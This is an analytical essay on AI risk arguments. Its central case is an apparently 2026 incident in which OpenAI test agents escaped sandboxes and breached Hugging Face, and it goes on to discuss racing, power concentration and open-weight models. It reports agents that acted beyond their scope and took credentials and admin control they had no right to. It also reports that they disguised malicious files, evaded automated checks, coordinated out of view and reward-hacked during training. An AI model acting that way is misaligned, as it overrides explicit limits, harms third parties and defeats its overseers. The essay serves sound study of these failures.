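None of these reasons is a wish to hurt anyone. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). He thought it was mapping out what it could do, and doing so fairly cautiously. METR also found that the agents wrote a great deal about evading automated checks and very little about deceiving people. In the clearest exceptions, agents gave innocent-sounding descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face.

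The agents did not put their own survival first either. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, because the others might learn from the result. This fits the view that machines have no survival instinct, but it also fits Bostrom's view that survival matters to an agent only as a means to its goal, since several volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing. The evidence on resources favours Omohundro. The agents collected login details and computing power that they had no right to, often without a definite plan for using them, although nobody had given them a desire for either.

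### Whether the agents did what OpenAI asked

In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

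The instructions do not support LeCun's first claim. METR found that OpenAI clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. The instructions did not mention Hugging Face as a target. In its summary, OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", so it does not think the agents followed its instructions.

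The agents had not misunderstood, either. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. There were exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset because it regarded this as manipulating a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan accepted the veto. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some wrote that they could see no way to report the problem, but they did not look for one.

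LeCun's claim is more plausible if "asked" includes what training rewarded. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the training of the model behind most of the attack and found that agents had become more likely to probe systems outside their tasks as training went on. The company had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool. On the message board, agents gave one another assignments, and METR thinks some agents may have treated these as legitimate instructions.

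The agents did roughly what their training had encouraged rather than what OpenAI asked them to do in July. This matters for the argument that a machine has a harmful aim only if somebody builds it in. People at OpenAI did build in the tendency to get around obstacles, but by accident, and they recognised much of it only when they reviewed the training after the attack. If an aim can get into a system without its makers noticing, its human origin gives little reason to think the system is safe.

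The agents were pursuing a score, but they had also begun to act out of loyalty to the group, which nobody had asked for. The rival description, that they exceeded their instructions in pursuit of a score, is closer to the evidence but too simple. The newsletter Big Technology says that the agents acted "in pursuit of a testing goal", and METR's findings about the scorer support this. But at least one agent sacrificed its own run to help another with a different task, which an agent seeking only a score would not do. Others joined the attack in the vague hope of finding something useful to share.

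### Whether OpenAI could have prevented it

LeCun also called the incidents "totally preventable", and a lot of evidence supports him. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them.

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in May, and some had reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a shared service and it failed. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and OpenAI took it offline, but incident responders did not grasp the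 importance of the agents' message board. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Stopping the tests in June and not restarting them would have prevented this attack.

What happened next is harder to blame on carelessness. OpenAI closed the gap it had found, replaced the damaged service and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began to exploit a different flaw, which neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. LeCun may be right that a better design would still have contained the agents, since a single flaw should not be enough to let anything out. But this sandbox had to withstand thousands of agents that were good at finding new flaws, while a sandbox for ordinary software only has to withstand accidents and known attacks.

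A simple calculation shows why the number of agents matters. Suppose each agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out, and 20,000 agents try independently. Then:

P(at least one gets out) = 1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

A barrier that stops 9,999 agents out of 10,000 would probably fail, because agents can share what they find, as they did in July. After one agent found working login details for Hugging Face, it posted them where the others could use them.

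OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have made a great difference. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software it normally provides for customers cut the rate at which agents compromised outside infrastructure to less than a hundredth. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. If these results hold up, they are good evidence for LeCun's view that engineering can deal with the problem. But if 1,000 agents out of 20,000 would have attacked outside systems without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, and all the other agents may be able to use what one of them discovers.

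A developer also cannot leave every safeguard on, because someone has to test the model without its filters to learn how dangerous it could be if a criminal removed them. During that test, safety depends mostly on the sandbox and the people monitoring it.

박 reports that LeCun suggested another remedy in Seoul, saying that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gives this idea little support. The version involved in the attack was not built to obey every request, yet some agents running on it took part while the separate filters were off. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, which would mean that the most important protection was outside the model.

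### How far the evidence reaches

Other companies' agents have also acted without permission. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. METR notes that agents from other companies have built improvised message boards too, and cites an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on unsanctioned behaviour in cybersecurity testing. These cases make it harder to blame all the unauthorized actions on one company's mistakes, but they come from the same unusual setting. An agent assigned to break into software has the tools to do so, and its task would be wrong in almost any other setting.

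The Hugging Face attack also needed an unusual combination of circumstances. OpenAI calls it an outlier that depended on impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that led them away from their tasks. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them reason, and it gave some of them far more time than its customers can buy. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board. This isn't enough to calculate how often an office assistant would break into another company's computers.

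Unauthorized actions also occurred outside the hacking test and involved more than one model. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried and failed to get around its network restrictions to fetch files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. A few days later, another agent searched for a missing file of protein data that it needed, using someone else's login token that it had found exposed online. Neither task involved attacking computers. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator control of an OpenAI service using material that the earlier agents had left behind.

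Most public information about these events comes from companies with a stake in how people see them. OpenAI has an interest in the claim that its commercial safeguards would have caught the attack, and METR did not check that claim. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the published account. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions, but they admit that in some drafting decisions they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders to investigate.

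The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The published account may therefore be too favorable to the agents, which is a reason to be cautious about the evidence that they meant no harm.

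METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training produced their behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to answer such questions after serious incidents and to judge whether the developer's fixes address the causes. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### "Preventable" and "inherently safe"

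LeCun blames the sandboxes, and if he is right, the attack is not evidence that the agents were malicious. But his explanation also implies that the agents needed sandboxes. A calculator running in the same leaky sandbox would not have harmed Hugging Face, so the harm depended on what was in the sandbox as well as on the leak.

An agent can be inherently safe and still need good containment if "inherently safe" means only that any harm must come from bad design, bad use or bad surroundings. The agents did harm because OpenAI trained them badly, gave them impossible tasks and put them in a poor sandbox. But nearly everything is inherently safe in this sense, including nerve gas, which does no harm in a perfect container but still needs the container.

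Chemical engineers use a stricter meaning, in which a system is inherently safe if it stays harmless when the barriers around it fail. Trevor Kletz, a British specialist in industrial accidents, argued in the 1970s that avoiding a dangerous substance is better than keeping it behind reliable valves. His slogan was "What you don't have, can't leak." The agents at OpenAI did not meet this standard, because they broke into another company when the barriers failed. An accident can be entirely preventable and still involve something dangerous, as most chemical plant explosions do.

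LeCun can reasonably reply that OpenAI had asked these agents to practise hacking, and that such an exercise needs a barrier even if no agent intends harm, so the need for one shows nothing about AI in general. The spreadsheet and protein file cases weaken this reply. In those cases, it was enough that persistent agents doing ordinary tasks found a route blocked. They then tried to get around a restriction or used somebody else's login.

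The incidents suggest that a developer who gives a capable agent tools and a hard task should expect that it may go outside the task, and should restrict what it can reach until there is good evidence about how it behaves when it gets stuck. One can accept this without believing that the agent is hostile or that AI threatens human survival. Big Technology calls the predictions of extinction guesswork, but says it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely, and asks what might happen when such systems control robots as well as websites.

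LeCun can accept all this and still hold that AI has no malice, that companies could have prevented these incidents and that a takeover is science fiction. But complaining that a sandbox was horribly designed amounts to asking for a better one. This explanation can't show that agents are safe without containment, because it makes their safety depend on how well somebody has contained them, and OpenAI's repair in July lasted about a day.

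## Strategic and social risks from AI that does as it is told

A better sandbox can stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, but it gives no protection when the instructions themselves are harmful. Even if machines had no drives of their own, training worked perfectly, and every AI system did exactly what its owner told it, capable AI would still give its owner power over other people. Anyone who wanted that power, or feared that a rival would get it first, would have a reason to hurry and take less care.

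Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were ready. An objection based on this power applies even if AI always obeys. Obedience makes the objection stronger, because an owner can do more with a system that reliably follows orders.

### Machines that people build to do harm

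The simplest case is someone deliberately building a malevolent system. Yampolskiy calls this the strongest argument against scepticism about AI risk, because researchers' precautions would not stop such a person. He adds that an earlier paper on malevolent AI led some senior researchers to contact its authors because they worried about its effect on funding.

The argument needs only two premises, that some people want to do serious harm and that a capable system can serve a harmful aim as well as a good one. Most of the arguments for safety are compatible with both. The no-drive argument holds that a machine has dangerous aims only if somebody builds them in, but in this case somebody does. A tool reports the best plan to anyone who asks, including people who want to do harm. The exception is the argument that intelligence brings better values, since a wise enough machine might refuse its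 maker's orders. But that argument depends on disputed premises about moral truth, and such a machine would no longer be doing as it was told.

So it is wrong to claim that AI is safe no matter who builds it. How much danger malicious builders add is a separate question, and Yampolskiy's list of objections includes the reply that malevolent AI is no worse than malevolent humans. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would like to kill a great many people, or about 800 people worldwide. If one in a hundred of them has the necessary skill, eight are dangerous. If AI raises that share to one in ten, 80 are dangerous, even though no more people want to kill and the AI does what it is told. If AI adds nothing to their skill, the number stays at eight and the reply is correct.

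### What AI adds to misuse

The evidence that AI helps attackers a lot is strongest for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute has an exercise that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is therefore good evidence about small, weakly defended networks, but much weaker evidence about well-defended ones, such as a bank's.

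In September The Next Web reported another result from the Institute. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were not misuse, because nobody had asked for them, but a model that can do this could presumably do it for a criminal. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and who gains more will depend partly on how quickly organisations install the repairs.

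The best evidence on the other side comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Together, the tasks represented the work of making a virus from genetic material. The trial found no significant benefit from the models, as 5.2 per cent of the novices who had them completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone.

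Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, which is too few to reveal a moderate difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are evidence against the idea that a chatbot from the summer of 2025 could turn a beginner into a capable virologist, but they don't rule out a substantial benefit or show what later models could do for people who already have laboratory skills.

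Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They can still say that giving to charity is not against a donor's interests. Campaigns also have to get people to listen, whereas study participants have already agreed to. But in earlier experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which gives someone who cares only about winning an argument a reason to choose the less truthful system.

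### A model of the race

Most people who build AI don't intend any harm, but they may still take risks to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs to a team are:

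It builds a safe AI: 1

Another team builds a safe AI: 1 − e

Any team causes a disaster: 0

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, µ, equally likely. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

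Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning. A team that drops to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. But the cut also adds one percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it 0.005. Cutting pays, and the other team reaches the same conclusion. They stop when the gain from a further small cut equals its cost:

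s × 0.01 = 0.5 × 0.01

s = 0.5

The winner therefore has a one-in-two chance of causing a disaster, and each team can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both had kept to complete safety, each could have expected 0.5. Neither team can reach that outcome alone, because each would gain by cutting safety a little while the other did not.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
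|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing rivalry between teams always lowers the risk, unless the risk is already zero. Adding teams usually raises it. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

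Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing, even about themselves. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. Whether it is better for teams to know only their own position or everyone's depends on how hostile they are and how much skill matters.

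The model is heavily simplified, with a single race, a single winner, equal enmity between all the teams, and no government to set rules. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. The teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, which no AI company does. Armstrong and colleagues also assume from the start that an unsafe AI can cause a disaster, so their model gives anyone who doubts this no reason to believe it. The model shows how sensible teams could end up taking risks that all of them would prefer to avoid, but a figure such as 50 per cent depends on the chosen inputs and is not a forecast.

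Safety may also slow companies down much less than the model implies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, argues that safety work affects the contest with China so little that nobody can be sure whether it helps or hurts. It puts America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one, worth a year or two of progress. In the model, µ is large when safety work causes little delay. In the table's first case, raising µ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero. The argument is most convincing for measures that cause little delay, such as testing, and much less so for a company considering a months-long pause in training its best model.

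### Amodei's call to slow down

By September 2026 Amodei, the head of one of the leading teams, was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that all of them should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

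Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. He argues that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He wants each leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

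In the two-team case, suppose one team publicly commits to complete safety. If the other keeps its safety level at 0.5, it will win seven times in eight, and the risk of disaster will fall only from 50 to 44 per cent. But the second team no longer has to cut safety so deeply to stay ahead, so its best choice rises to about 0.82. At that level it wins two times in three, and the risk falls to about 12 per cent. The team that made the promise also does better than before, because a one-in-three chance of a safe win is worth more to it than an even chance of a win that ends in disaster half the time.

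But this team could do even better by secretly lowering its safety to about 0.7. Its rival has good reason to believe the promise only if somebody can check it, which is the best argument for Amodei's evaluators.

Sam Altman, the head of rival OpenAI, responded that his company would also admit independent evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, adds that Altman was prepared to slow down without waiting for Congress. Elon Musk also endorsed the call to slow down, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

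Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) also argues for slowing the release of models while letting development continue. It compares AI companies with drug companies, which may invent dangerous compounds but have to test a medicine before selling it. A similar rule for AI would protect customers from a faulty model, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

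### Who would enforce a slowdown

Other critics doubt that the industry can supervise itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of what company staff earn would soon apply for jobs there, while the money to match staff salaries would come from people with a stake in the company's success. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

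Karpf's point about enforcement is strong. In the two-team case, a promise lowers the risk only slightly unless the other team trusts it, and an evaluator the company can dismiss gives that team little reason to trust it. Evaluators without legal powers can still be useful. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI could not fine anyone, but they told the public a great deal that it would not otherwise have known.

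The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises nearly the opposite concern, that the rules would be too burdensome. It argues that new companies could not afford to comply as large ones could, so a slowdown would protect Anthropic from competition. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator, so Karpf's question about salaries is a practical one.

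Competition law is a further obstacle, because rivals that agree to limit what they produce may be breaking it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when this would clearly help. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". These positions can be reconciled, because companies can share test results and accident reports without agreeing on how fast to improve their products, and an agreement about speed gives the public much more reason for suspicion. A legal limit that applied to everyone would avoid the problem, since it would not depend on a private agreement between companies.

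Amodei moved in that direction in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of progress more generally. He still opposes a complete halt. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers and rivals copy them. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

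In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes others race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says his method works best for the leader. Whether Anthropic has made the race safer depends on how fast its rivals would have gone without it, which nobody can observe.

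### The race with China

Governments see a race between countries as well as companies. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic itself maintains that democracies must lead in AI. Chinese commentators saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to hold their country back. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the state-run Global Times, which saw an effort to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". In the race model's terms, enmity between the two countries is high. Amodei's support for limits on chip exports to China may help keep America ahead, but it also makes his call for cooperation harder for Beijing to trust.

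ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the concern that China might overtake America if America slowed down. It argues that Chinese companies move faster because they follow American ones. They train on the output of American models, adopt methods that others have already proved, and buy training material once it becomes cheaper. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies recover about half of this by training on American models' output. The observed lead is about seven months.

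If American companies held each new model back for another six months, their Chinese rivals would also wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore expects delayed releases to leave the real gap much as it is. Limits on computing power would reduce America's lead, but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, and the situation is changing. Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data its imitators can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, Chinese companies will depend less on American models, and a delay will hold them back less.

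OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies agree not to pass certain capability thresholds until researchers can understand and monitor their models better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The thresholds could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not say where the first limit should be. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company has published its progress on this measure, although competitors could use the information.

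Armstrong and colleagues argue that a company may hurry if it learns that a rival is just behind. Publishing the scores without agreeing on a limit could therefore make the race worse. But nobody can enforce a limit without measurements, and Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. The scores would be most useful if the companies agreed on a limit first.

### Concentration of power

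In the race model, having fewer teams usually reduces the risk of an accident, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But merging can increase the risk of tyranny, because if everyone joined a single project and it succeeded, whoever ran it would control an extraordinarily powerful technology. Altman has named excessive power in the hands of one person or company as one of the two main risks from AI, along with loss of control. OpenAI argues that competition between many companies helps to prevent such a concentration of power.

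Even a harsh dictator relies on officials, police and engineers, any of whom may refuse an order, work slowly or talk to a journalist. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, it collapsed partly because soldiers and security officers would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check on power if it did these people's work and was loyal to a single leader. They also warned that a few people might have access to much better systems than everyone else, or might secretly train widely used systems to serve them.

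Successful safety training would not solve this problem, because a system that always obeys its owner will also obey an owner who wants to overthrow the government. A developer could train it to refuse such orders, but then it would not simply be doing as it was told, and somebody would have to decide which orders it should refuse. Besides the AI, the leaders of a coup would need control of weapons, buildings and communications, which are still run mostly by people. The argument is weaker until armies and ministries replace those people with AI.

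### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose power without a coup or any single decision. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its own future through many small changes, each of which seemed reasonable at the time. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
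2. AI becomes able to do more of this work, and to do it better or more cheaply.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it, even if their leaders would rather not.
4. As institutions need people less, people have less power to bargain, strike or refuse.
5. The changes reinforce one another, for example when companies that rely on AI use their wealth to obtain laws that suit them.
6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse what has happened.

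No machine has to disobey anyone. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that can sell oil has less reason to keep its citizens productive and fairly content than one that depends on their taxes.

People could lose influence even as they grew richer. Suppose that wages make up 60 per cent of a country's income. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, but the share that goes to wages falls to 10 per cent. Total wages have risen by two-thirds, so workers can buy more. But 90 per cent of the country's income now comes from something other than their work, and a general strike would threaten a much smaller share of it.

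Critics answer that people have sources of power other than their labour. Pensioners have mostly stopped working, yet politicians court them because they vote. People can own shares in the companies that use AI, and governments can tax those companies and distribute the money. Norway is rich in oil and is still a democracy. These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that a country should have such institutions before its government stops needing its people's work. Ownership also helps only those who own something, and if a few people own most of the AI, power is again concentrated.

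Another reply is that people with obedient AI could ask it to warn them of the danger and help them respond. Kulveit has complained that such answers resemble a shell game, in which the difficult part of the problem keeps moving. A warning would help people who were losing power without noticing, but it would be much less useful in a race, where a company may understand what is happening and still replace its staff because its competitors have done so. AI could perhaps help competitors reach and enforce an agreement, but only if they wanted one.

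Critics can also question the second and third steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI, and if they are right, institutions will still need people. Earlier machines replaced a great deal of labour without making workers powerless, partly because new kinds of work appeared. Kulveit and colleagues' argument works only if AI can do the new work too. Nobody has shown that it will, and the slow adoption of AI gives people time to find out. But gradual change is easy to ignore, and the argument does not require the change to be fast.

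### Are these risks of AI or of people?

Someone who thinks AI is inherently safe can reply that all these risks come from people and institutions, and that criminals, reckless companies and dictators existed long before computers. This is largely right about where the harmful aims come from, and people who worry about AI often agree. Amodei writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices" of those who build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that building it carries a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but doubts that careful management will be enough for superintelligence.

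The reply can change which controls are chosen, but it gives no reason to do without them. Morphine has no motives and works as doctors expect, yet hospitals lock it up because of the people who might take it. A sandbox is a sensible precaution against an agent that oversteps its task, but it does nothing to stop a customer who wants help with a crime. For that, a company has to filter requests, watch for suspicious use, and perhaps check who its customers are. A race requires rules that bind every competitor, and someone with the power to verify compliance.

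Restricting access to a powerful system can concentrate power further, since those who still have access gain an advantage over everyone else. Courts, outside auditors and laws on what governments and companies may do with AI then have to constrain those users. Addressing gradual disempowerment would require broader measures, such as taxes, wider ownership and a rule that reserves certain decisions for people. So anyone who argues that the danger comes from people rather than machines has to decide who should be able to use a capable model and who should oversee them.

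## Whether capable models should be locked away

An AI developer can keep a trained model's parameters, or weights, on its own servers, where it can filter, record or refuse customers' requests. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone can download, change and run the model without asking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "open-weight" rather than open source, because most developers who publish weights do not release the training data and code.

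People who think AI needs no containment usually want developers to publish their models. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may also want this, because they fear what a few companies would do if only they had the technology.

### The case for publishing

In October 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He feared that their warnings would lead governments to ban open models and leave a handful of companies in charge of AI. His concern is plausible, because costly rules burden small developers most. Meta was publishing its own models at the time, so it had a stake in keeping open models legal. LeCun's accusation is a good reason to check who benefits from a proposed rule and to limit the burden on small developers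 where possible, but a rule can benefit its sponsors and still protect the public.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a broader argument from the same fear in August 2026. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss. In his Meta essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases he deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He thinks cybersecurity works the same way. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair the flaws first. He adds that the police and the armed forces will have more computing power than criminals, and so will get more out of the same models.

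The lawyer example works because the two sides in a trial have similar tasks. Attack and defence are often less alike. A homeowner has to close every window because a burglar needs only one open. For biological weapons, Zuckerberg wants not only balance but also tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments. He says Meta should change its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear, but that would be too late for any model whose weights were already public.

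Giving everyone access to a model is different from giving everyone its weights. Zuckerberg's plan consists mostly of AI agents that Meta would run for billions of people, and he promises to publish only "some" models. He also wants Meta's independent directors to approve the safety criteria for each release, so he does not think a company should publish whatever it builds. Running agents for billions of people would concentrate great power in Meta, even with the private mode he proposes. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* objects that the future he describes would mainly benefit Meta.

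Openness also allows scrutiny, an argument for it that doesn't depend on any theory of power. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain that several kinds of safety and security research require the weights. Companies also regularly retire their closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues that people can fix an open model's flaws because everyone can see them. He was answering Guillaume Princen, an Anthropic executive, who had said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

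Gilbert's point is true of ordinary open-source software, where a programmer can read the faulty line and correct it, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Tse and colleagues note that even when someone does produce a fix, it helps only the users who install it, whereas the owner of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once.

The best recent example in favour of openness is Hugging Face's defence against an attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, the company had to use a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. OpenAI had switched off its filters for the attacking agents, while Hugging Face couldn't get comparable help. Developers could avoid this by approving trusted defenders in advance, but they cannot know who the next victim will be.

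### What a developer gives up

A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, but it can't take back a model it has published. Even if websites remove the files at the developer's request, people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and copies soon spread across the internet.

Publishing also weakens a model's safeguards. A service's filters run on the company's own computers, so they don't come with the download. Safety training does, but a user can remove much of it with further training and then share the altered model, so one skilled person can supply many unskilled ones. Tse and colleagues add that users can weaken safety training by accident when they train the model on harmless data for another purpose. The developer cannot see how people use their copies or trace an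 attack to a particular user.

Tse and colleagues also mention limits to the danger. The largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the people best able to misuse them already have considerable resources. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, publishes its own models, and strict rules would hurt it. They may still be right, but there is little evidence on either side. OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox built by specialists, and people who download an agent can run it without a sandbox.

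### The marginal risk test

*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This is weaker evidence against publishing weights than it may seem, because hackers also use laptops and search engines, and the report leaves open how many of the attacks would have succeeded without the model.

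Kapoor and colleagues designed a test for questions of this kind. It measures marginal risk, meaning the harm that open models add to what people could already do with older technology or closed models. The test has six steps, and one of their own examples was the use of AI to find flaws in software automatically:

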